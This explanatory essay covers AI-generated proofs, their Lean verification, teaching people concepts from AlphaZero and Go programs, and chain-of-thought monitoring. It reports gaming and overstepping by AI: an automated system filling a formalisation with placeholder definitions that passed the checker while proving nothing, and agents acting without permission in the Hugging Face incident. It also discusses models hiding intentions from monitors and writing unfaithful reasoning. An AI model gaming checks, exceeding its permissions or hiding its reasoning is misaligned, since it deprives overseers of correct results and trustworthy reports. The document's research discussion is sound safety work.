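
A formal proof can also establish less than its author hoped. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist with no training in mathematics, believed he had shown that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer declined to look for the mistake in his sixty pages and suggested that he formalise them with the help of AI. Lean accepted every step except one, where he had gone from "this polynomial is not the square of a polynomial" to "its values are never squares". This doesn't follow. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but when t is 0 it equals 1, which is a square. Fukui had thought he understood his proof, and found out that he didn't by formalising it. He could finish only by adding the missing claim as a hypothesis, so Lean certified only that no such magic square exists *if* the claim holds.

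### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 an AI produced a proof that people understood quickly. It addressed a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. With four points the answer is five, from two equilateral triangles that share a side. For large n, a carefully scaled square grid gives slightly more pairs than any fixed multiple of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, he conjectured that for any exponent above 1, however close, the number of pairs is less than n raised to that power once n is large enough.

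On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved this. The model used class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory developed for other purposes, to construct arrangements that exceeded the ceiling. Park (2026) reports in *Automation Without Understanding* that nine mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, published a companion paper the same day. They must have had the argument in advance. They verified it, simplified it and put it into terms other mathematicians could use. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's most prestigious journal.

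Formalising the disproof went less well. When one team set an automated system to write it in Lean, Mathlib lacked the necessary number theory, so the system filled the gap with placeholder definitions that passed the checker but proved nothing. A second team succeeded only by assuming two deep results of class field theory without proof. Both results are long established, so assuming them casts little doubt on the disproof. By the summer, mathematicians understood the argument, but the formal check still depended on those two results.

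### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a four-page note and an archive of Lean code containing 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The archive proves the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The note describes how the proof came about but does not contain it.

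Alpöge had started from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a counterpart of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, and had steered the work towards a similar situation. By his account, Claude then far outpaced him. To control a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed chaining about √X theta lifts, which are operations that carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. He had tried generating a prose version, but it passed 250,000 pages, and its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be greater or less than ½. He decided to publish only the Lean version.

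Certification took about a day. The week before, Buzzard had set out four conditions for trusting a Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software, went through them in a joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the archive on their own machines and got the same raw proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers then accepted the raw proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one.

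The joint statement covers the original hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports checks at the University of Waterloo that also cover the generalisation. The checks showed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations behind them and detected no errors.

Fukui reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) addressed the remaining worry that everyone had missed a subtle flaw in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. He connected the result to statements that don't mention zeros. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, concerns the sum of the divisors of a whole number n. If H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, then the divisors of n never add up to more than H + e^H × ln H. For n = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to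 12, and the formula gives about 12.8. A schoolchild with a calculator can understand this inequality, which holds for every n if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

### How long it would take to read

A mathematician who read Lean at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, with no days off, would get through 2,880 lines a day. The original archive would take her 6,033 days, or about sixteen and a half years.

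On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code, and is roughly 150 times shorter than the original. At the same pace, the same reader would finish it in 39 days. By 26 November six kernels had accepted the proof. Fukui quotes the group's warning that "No mathematician has read it through".

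A 150-fold reduction in five days suggests that most of the original length came from how Claude had written the proof. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had taken eleven days and more than 13 million lines to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, though number theorists had understood the proof since the 1990s. The size of a formal proof is therefore poor evidence that its ideas are beyond people, since the first version sets only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof.

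The reading times are also too short, because ten seconds is enough to read a line of Lean but often not enough to understand its purpose. Sernau's group released a second version for people to read, which Rubinstein puts at about 300,000 lines, or 104 days of reading at that rate. It is about four times as long as the compact edition's code, because a readable proof needs names, intermediate results and repetition that a kernel doesn't need.

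### How far people have got with the proof

The outline is already fairly easy to follow. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps. The first shows that certain weighted sums over the primes never rise much above √x on some stretches of the number line, and that such stretches occur as far out as one likes. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line, where the real part is ½, would make such a sum exceed that bound somewhere on one of those stretches, so there are no zeros to the right of the line. The third uses a known symmetry, by which any zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image on the right, so there are none on the left either.

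The second and third steps are well-understood mathematics, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which uses chains of theta lifts, Galois representations and other machinery that few people know in full. Rubinstein's own guide, which he wrote with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. It is meant to be a human-readable account of the proof for the zeta function alone. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean archive for those.

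On 24 November Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration in which mathematicians work on one problem together. One of its goals is a human-readable proof. Sawin was also one of the nine who explained the unit distance disproof in May. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-Functions* (2026) followed at the end of November. Its references range from Schur functions in algebra to the unitary representations of Lie groups. Few people know all of those subjects, so even a complete written proof will need several kinds of expert to read it. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians were interested enough to crowd into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

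People began to understand the proof within two weeks, which counts against the idea that it is incomprehensible. But in late November Fukui judged that mathematicians had not yet read and absorbed the argument, and two weeks is too short to tell whether the hard step will yield an idea that people can grasp.

A long delay before people understand a proof isn't inevitable when AI does much of the work. On the day of Alpöge's release, Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The top result was a theorem about idealised fluids, which Alpöge and two colleagues had proved with heavy help from AI, written up for human readers and formalised in Lean. The generalised Riemann hypothesis was last.

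### How AI-written proofs differ from human ones

Aryal tried to test whether formal proofs by AI are long mainly because of how they are written. He used the library of mathematics that OpenAI had released in October. He picked 96 of its 524 projects at random, about as many as his laptop could handle, compiled them and examined the proof terms. For comparison he used Mathlib, which people wrote and where other contributors review each addition before it is accepted. After excluding very small projects and very short proofs, he had about 26,000 proofs from OpenAI and 143,000 from Mathlib.

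His main measure concerns repetition. A proof that needs the same piece of reasoning in five places can spell it out five times, or prove it once as a lemma and cite it. Aryal calculated how much each fully spelled-out proof could shrink if every repeated piece were proved only once, and how much of that reduction the actual proof achieved. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the possible reduction and OpenAI's achieve 31%. As a rough illustration, if a fully spelled-out proof has 1,000 steps and could shrink to 600, it would have about 710 steps at Mathlib's rate and about 875 at OpenAI's.

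Part of the gap comes from automated tactics, which are commands that search for a proof automatically and tend to produce bulky terms. Among proofs that use no automation, the figures are 86% for Mathlib and 55% for OpenAI. Aryal also found that intermediate claims make 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Those claims serve no useful purpose, much like the opening of Alpöge's 250,000 pages.

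The results do not show that the AI reasons in an alien way. OpenAI's proofs are longer mainly because they call more automation, and once Aryal set that aside, they were no more compressible than Mathlib's. They contain repeated structure of the kind that people turn into lemmas, but OpenAI's model didn't do this with much of it. Even after an adjustment for automation, the mix of logical steps in OpenAI's proofs differs from Mathlib's 3.4 to 3.9 times as much as random samples of Mathlib differ from the rest of it. This comparison doesn't control for subject matter, so some of the difference may only reflect which theorems the model was proving.

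Mathlib is also a demanding standard, since its contributors have polished it for years, while OpenAI's projects are closer to first drafts. To test this, Aryal used a simple language model trained on Mathlib's text to measure how predictable other code was. Mathlib's own text scored 5.15 bits per token, human research projects written to prove one particular result scored 6.67, and OpenAI's projects scored 7.00, with higher scores meaning less predictable text. By this measure, the human projects were much closer to OpenAI's code than to Mathlib. Differences in naming accounted for three quarters of the gap between OpenAI and Mathlib. Some of the difference in compression may also be a difference between drafts and finished work.

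The amount of repetition in a proof is only a rough measure of how hard it is to understand. A program could remove every repeated step and leave hundreds of lemmas that mean nothing to anyone. A good lemma saves space, but mathematicians value it because it isolates an idea they can use elsewhere.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

The geometer William Thurston gave the classic account of that in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought that what mathematicians produce is human understanding of mathematics, and that theorems and proofs are valuable mostly for the understanding they bring. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map, with a computer check too long for anyone to do by hand. Thurston thought the dispute over their proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem,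 and that people knew it was true but still wanted to understand why.

Thurston also gave an unflattering example from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers), but others found his papers hard to absorb. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field and advising students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", although plenty of good questions remained. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he worked much harder to help others learn his way of thinking, and the subject grew.

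Something similar could now happen in many fields at once. In October OpenAI released several hundred papers by an unreleased model. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, thought some of the ideas were tremendous but found the papers "atrociously written", and some of them wrong. He argued that even settling every question in the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures in number theory, would no more have "solved" number theory than the periodic table solved chemistry. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argued that anyone who proves a theorem has a responsibility to explain what they did and which steps are new, and that a human who posted work like this would have to revise it. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite the papers so people could follow them.

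The same disagreement came up over the Riemann hypothesis. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari, blogging as Persiflage in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), asked whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash instead. He thought Conrad had in mind a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and wrote that having a proof and understanding it are now "clearly two quite different things". He compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an infinite library and takes it off the shelf for everyone to read, and concluded that "now the work on RH can begin". He later accepted that the library image gave Alpöge too little credit.

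A reader of his blog pointed out that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either, yet mathematicians accept it. Its original proof is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, but each article had an author who understood it and could answer questions. When Alpöge released his archive, no human had understood some parts of it. Mathematicians had good reason to believe the theorem because the check was so thorough, but they had nobody to ask about the argument.

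Many of the complaints are about poor exposition, which AI systems may be able to fix. Claude did most of the work of cutting the Riemann proof to 1/150 of its length, and three AI systems helped Rubinstein draft a guide within a day or two. Aryal lists tools that shorten formal proofs automatically, including one that cuts proofs of competition problems by more than half. If machines can write a proof, shorten it and explain it well, human mathematicians may have no special role in producing mathematics under Thurston's view.

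Fukui accepts that an AI may write an excellent explanation of a proof. He calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why an "understanding debt", and argues that people close it only when they can use the ideas themselves, because "methods only travel through minds". He seems right about what closes the gap, since an explanation that nobody absorbs doesn't add to human understanding, however good it is. But his claim about how methods travel is doubtful if he means human minds. On 29 November Axiom Math, which builds an automated prover, posted a preprint on the Riemann hypothesis for another class of functions. If a machine carried Alpöge's method over to that problem, the method travelled without any human having to understand it.

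Mathematicians may therefore have to pursue understanding for its own sake, or so that they can question what machines produce, even when new theorems no longer depend on it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants universities to give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of credit that a proof of an open problem has traditionally earned. Proofs used to be a convenient proxy for understanding, but they stop being one when a machine can produce them without it. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, set up an experiment in using AI to enhance human understanding of mathematics rather than substitute for it. People might also learn new concepts directly from a stronger system, as some grandmasters have from the chess program AlphaZero, but that depends partly on teaching.

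People are digesting the Riemann proof quickly, but other machine proofs may take longer because no other theorem attracts so many volunteers. OpenAI's October papers cover 372 results, most of which interest a few dozen specialists at best. AI systems could explain them all, but somebody would still have to spend weeks learning each one. People will probably come to understand the machine proofs they care most about and rely on a kernel to check the rest.

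### Questions with no formal statement

That would be tolerable in mathematics, where the kernel is trustworthy. Park wants to extend the method to AI systems that advise on consequential matters, by having them put the claims a decision depends on into a form that independent tools can check. He acknowledges that a valid proof can rest on false premises, serve the wrong objective or answer a badly specified question.

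Suppose a city asks an AI where to build three clinics. Given a map, a table of travel times and a list of prices, a program could verify that the proposed sites put every resident within thirty minutes of a clinic and cost less than $40 million. It could not verify that the travel times hold in January or that the builders will keep to their prices, because that depends on measurement and on what people do. No proof could settle whether thirty minutes for everyone is a better goal than ten minutes for the sickest districts, and residents who disagree about that would want the program to check different statements.

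The Riemann hypothesis did not have these problems because mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for more than a century, and experts had written the formal version before anyone had a proof to fit it to. Fukui points out that a proof deserves more scrutiny when its author also chose the statement. The AI that proposes the clinic plan might well draft the criteria for judging it too. The council would do better to fix the criteria first and have someone else formalise them. It could then ask for a proof of any part of the plan that allows one, and would at least know which parts it was taking on trust.

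## Whether a more capable system can teach people what it knows

People can use a proof checker to confirm that a machine's result is correct, but they still have to find the idea behind it themselves. If the machine could teach them the idea, they would have a better chance of keeping up with systems that know more than they do. Most of the evidence on whether such teaching works comes from board games, where programs have been stronger than any person for years and the result of a game shows who was right.

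### What only the machine knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) picture the problem as two overlapping circles. One circle, H, contains what people know and what that knowledge lets them do. The other, M, contains the same for a machine. The part of M outside the overlap, written M − H, is what only the machine knows. Their example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a very strong move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

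An AI system's concepts can overlap heavily with human ones even when nobody planned it. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts could be predicted from its activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess network and detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. It concludes that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". A low score shows only that human concepts fit those layers badly. The network may be using ideas that people have never come across but could learn, or ideas that they could never form. If people were successfully taught one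 of these ideas, that would show they can learn it.

### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

To give such lessons, Schut and colleagues first had to find a concept to teach, without knowing in advance what it was. AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search that explores possible continuations, rates them and picks the best line. The researchers compared the network's activations along the chosen line with those along lines the search had rated clearly worse. They then looked for a concept vector, a list of numbers that gives positions on the chosen line a higher score than the matching positions on the rejected ones.

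A position's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the corresponding number in the vector. Suppose there were only three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) on the good line and (2, 3, 4) on the bad one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 5 and 3, so it separates the two. Many other vectors would too, and the researchers chose the one whose entries have the smallest total, ignoring minus signs. This makes most of the entries zero, which keeps irrelevant information out. Finding this vector is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is merely better than its neighbours. The real vectors are far longer, and one of the layers they studied has 16,384 activations.

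A vector of this kind has no name or description. To show what it stood for, the researchers collected other positions in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's choice from worse lines. These positions, called prototypes, served as chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. Most candidate vectors stood for familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers applied two filters to remove them.

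The first filter tested whether another AI could learn the concept. For each candidate concept, the researchers chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version about the best move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. Students trained instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

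The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and found the basic patterns that combine to form each set of activations. They accepted a concept if AlphaZero's patterns always reproduced its vector more accurately than the same number of human patterns did. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both. The test measures novelty only indirectly, because it relies on what grandmasters play. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky under time pressure.

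### What four grandmasters learned

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first solved about four puzzles per concept without help. They then studied the same puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero had calculated, with no labels or explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

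| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the fourth player a final score of 44%, which would be seven of 16. Either way, that player improved by one puzzle.

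After being taught one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. In one puzzle for that concept, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that left a small hole in front of Black's king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which breaks one of the first rules that chess players learn. The sacrifice works because of the hole, without which White would be lost. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster had begun to extend the concept, although Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common.

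Of the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. People may still be able to learn the other five. Schut and colleagues mention overthinking and uneven difficulty as possible reasons for the failures. With only four puzzles before the lesson and four after, a player's failure to learn a concept looks the same as a harder second set of puzzles.

The evidence for successful teaching is also limited. Schut and colleagues report that grandmasters solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but the spread of results over the 13 concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The grandmasters probably did improve, but by a very uncertain amount. The cause is also unclear because the human study had no control group. The AI students' results were compared with results from random positions, but no grandmasters spent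 the same hours on random AlphaZero puzzles. The players may have just learned to look for strange moves, although Schut and colleagues argue that players at this level always do. Because "correct" meant agreeing with AlphaZero, a player who found a different move of equal strength got no credit. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

### Learning from machines with a comparison group

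A larger experiment included the control group that the earlier one lacked, but its lesson was much easier. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, recruited 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a network of linked nodes. A player who always took the best available link could earn up to 2,000 points. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 points reached links worth 400 each and could earn up to 2,650. People dislike losses, so few try this. A small neural network learned this strategy within five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

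The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first-generation players were machines. Later players saw the scores of several players from the generation before, picked one to learn from, copied that player's solutions and then solved new networks alone. In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the better strategy. In those that had started with machines, people were still using it in the last generation in nine cases out of 15. In each generation that learned from others, about 30% to 50% of the players in these populations also described the strategy in writing, so many of them weren't just copying.

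The strategy, accepting early losses to reach larger gains, can be stated in one sentence. In pilot experiments, people found simpler strategies by themselves and could neither learn nor pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. Machines can therefore teach people things that are hard to discover but easy to pass on, though nobody knows how much of a superintelligence's knowledge would be like that. Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold as an example of a system whose knowledge is hard to pass on, because biologists have so far not gained new intuitions from its predictions.

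### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used one such program to rate 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game.

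The professionals apparently learned something general from the program, rather than only memorising its moves. Shin and colleagues tested this by looking at situations in which memory is little help. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from the program's choice, and these improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had entered a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better. So did replies to opponents who had just strayed from the program's recommendations.

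*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that professional Go players improved very little after AlphaGo's debut, and clearly improved only once they had open-source programs and analysis tools to study with. The timing fits the idea that they needed to see the machine's reasoning, not just lose to it, although they also had much more practice material from then on.

Other measurements suggest a smaller effect. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fates of separate groups of stones depend on one another. Professionals now keep more of the board unsettled at once, as the strongest programs do, but this change began around 2008, when the programs were still weaker than professionals. Unlike the programs, the players also make more mistakes as the fights accumulate. *Collective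 creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) finds that superhuman AI disrupted Go openings only modestly and briefly when viewed against four centuries of recorded games.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites research showing that training with computers raised chess players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players, with no gain at world-champion level. Ratings compare players with each other, so they could miss an improvement that all the champions shared. Learning from the same teacher may also have a drawback, since *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that chess players' openings become less varied as they use more AI feedback.

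### A tutor with a picture of its pupil

The grandmasters and the Go professionals had to learn from examples because AlphaZero and its relatives, unlike language models, cannot talk. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should help people understand it, an approach the paper calls agentic interpretability. The model holds a long conversation with a person, works out what she knows and where she is confused, and uses this to choose its next explanation or question. She in turn comes to understand the model better. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine the internals of a model that plays no active part.

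Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can converse. It detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, so it designs puzzles just beyond what she can do alone, introduces one new concept in small steps and answers her questions. Nobody has yet tested such a tutor on knowledge that people lack. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to test, because the pupil's replies shape the lesson and no two conversations would be the same.

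Experiments in teaching ordinary subjects suggest how such a tutor should behave. In one that Yao describes, high-school students with access to standard ChatGPT got 48% better grades on mathematics practice problems but 17% worse grades in an exam without it. Students whose AI tutor gave hints also did better in practice, and did no worse in the exam. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with a better result, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were largest among people who asked it to explain concepts, though they chose to use it that way and may have been keener students. Merely working beside a capable system can also erode skill. Yao cites a study of doctors whose detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI assistance was introduced.

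### New words for machine concepts

A tutor for M − H might also lack the words to explain a new concept. Any description in existing words makes the concept seem more like old ones, so Kim and colleagues suggest coining words, such as a label for the 37th superhuman chess idea. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this in a language model. A model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. The researchers add an invented word and adjust only its numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until asking for "a [new word] answer" produces answers like the examples they have collected. For seven simple concepts, including flattery and deliberately wrong answers, the new words moved the model's behaviour an average of 92% of the way from its default to the examples.

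They then asked the model what the invented words meant. It could often define them, even though it had never seen a definition. They tested a definition by putting it into the request in place of the word and checking whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way. Longer definitions achieved 83% of the intended change on average, and the best single-word synonyms achieved 39%.

Google's small model Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for an invented word that meant "answer in a single sentence". When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini, another Google model that had never encountered the invented word, from 37 sentences to four. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works for models but doesn't have that meaning for people.

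The method has so far been better at naming human concepts than at revealing new ones. The researchers chose most of the concepts and could have described them in a few words. The main exception was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, which is closer to a machine's own standard for a good answer. The "lack" result shows that a definition can also pass the researchers' test without teaching people anything. A new word helps people only if they can learn to use it correctly themselves.

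### Explanations that persuade without teaching

A tutor that knows what its pupil believes and where she is confused can use that knowledge to mislead her, so Yampolskiy's worry about lies tailored to the listener applies here. Explanations can also do harm without being lies. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers whether or not the answers were right. A wrong answer with a fluent explanation is hard to tell from a right one, particularly for someone who couldn't have solved the problem alone.

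In recent experiments, AI explanations often neither improved people's decisions nor made them more confident. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who read an AI's reasons followed its predictions more often, but their decisions were no more accurate on average and their confidence was no better matched to their accuracy. Fewer of those who read persuasive explanations outperformed the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), confidence was 5.7 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale with or without explanations. In these experiments, going along with the AI was a greater danger than becoming overconfident.

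One study, however, found a clear benefit from an AI's explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%. The AI alone scored 60%, so the explanations must have helped people catch some of its mistakes. People who saw explanations written by human experts got 55.5%. The AI's explanations probably helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step against the text. Readers usually can't check an AI's reasons for a medical prognosis this way.

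A second AI asked to check an explanation can also be misled by it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models as judges of answers, some of which were wrong. The judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 13 percentage points when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Explanations written to be persuasive had no greater effect than plain ones.

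The best way to tell teaching from persuasion is to take the explanation away and give the pupil a new problem, as both the AlphaZero study and Brinkmann's experiment did. A pupil who has only been persuaded will usually fail. This test works well for chess, where the pupil can try the idea on the board, and less well for a subject like economic policy, where the result may take twenty years to appear and have several other possible causes.

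It also works only for what the tutor chose to teach. A player could pass every test on her new concepts without knowing that the tutor had withheld the ones that would beat it. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach relies on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a model that is trying to deceive. They think inspective methods may be better suited to high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two in what they call "open-model surgery", in which researchers alter a model's activations while questioning it. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with the researchers' changes.

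## Reading a model's written reasoning and its internal states

People who do not want to depend on an AI system's explanations of itself can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, or examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The chain of thought is in ordinary language but may leave out whatever produced the answer. The activations include everything the model computed, but nobody can interpret them without a way to relate them to things people understand.

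### Why written reasoning can be informative

Models reason in writing mainly because it improves their answers. To produce each word, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and a problem may need more successive steps than those layers can perform. The model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next word. On a hard enough problem, the text is therefore part of the calculation, and a reader can see at least some of how the model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues called this "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety in the subtitle of their 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

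AI companies now use other AI systems to read models' chains of thought and flag signs of misconduct. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses the Hugging Face incident, arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running at the time.

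Experiments also provide evidence that what models write about their decisions is informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one model could predict another's behaviour better after reading the other model's explanations of itself. Accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and chains of thought led to the same conclusion. The explanations from the best models corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions, so they were useful but far from complete.

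### What the text can leave out

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the calculation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways it can be unfaithful. The model may reach an answer first and then write a plausible argument for it. It may need the extra calculation that comes with writing more words, even though the words have little to do with that calculation. Or the text may carry information in a form that an ordinary reader would not notice.

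Researchers test for each failure differently. They can add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as that a professor favours C. If the model switches from B to C and its reasoning argues for C without mentioning the professor, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer. To check whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, researchers can alter the reasoning partway through and see whether the answer changes as it should. To check for hidden information, they can reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether the model does worse. No single test catches all three failures, so a good score on one does not show that the reasoning is faithful.

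A model's written reasoning is more likely to be unfaithful when the task requires less of it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites MonitorBench, a benchmark on which monitoring worked less well when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps towards it. A monitor that reads chains of thought should therefore be better at catching a long plan than a quick decision.

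It is unclear whether more capable models explain themselves more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models succeeded more often at editing a text so that their own classification of it would change. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend within two families of openly available models, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, but no clear trend among proprietary models, which include the most capable. They suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability.

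### Training choices that threaten readability

A developer who sees a model writing about cheating may be tempted to penalise such passages during training. The penalty shrinks if the model stops cheating, but also if it only stops writing about cheating. Davies and Bearman warn that such penalties create pressure to hide bad intentions without changing the behaviour.

Training can also change the language of the reasoning. If training scores only the final answer, the reasoning doesn't have to be good English, and researchers have seen leading models use words in ways that look unnatural to people. When OpenAI published excerpts from the reasoning of some misbehaving agents, it added "plain-language interpretations" next to the originals.

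The most serious threat to reading models' written reasoning is that they may stop reasoning in words. In a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token passes on less than 17 bits of information. If the model's activations at that point consist of 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, they hold 160,000 bits. Feeding the activations straight back into the network, often called latent reasoning, could preserve far more of the intermediate work and might make the model faster and more capable. Research models already do this, but no developer has confirmed using it in a leading commercial model.

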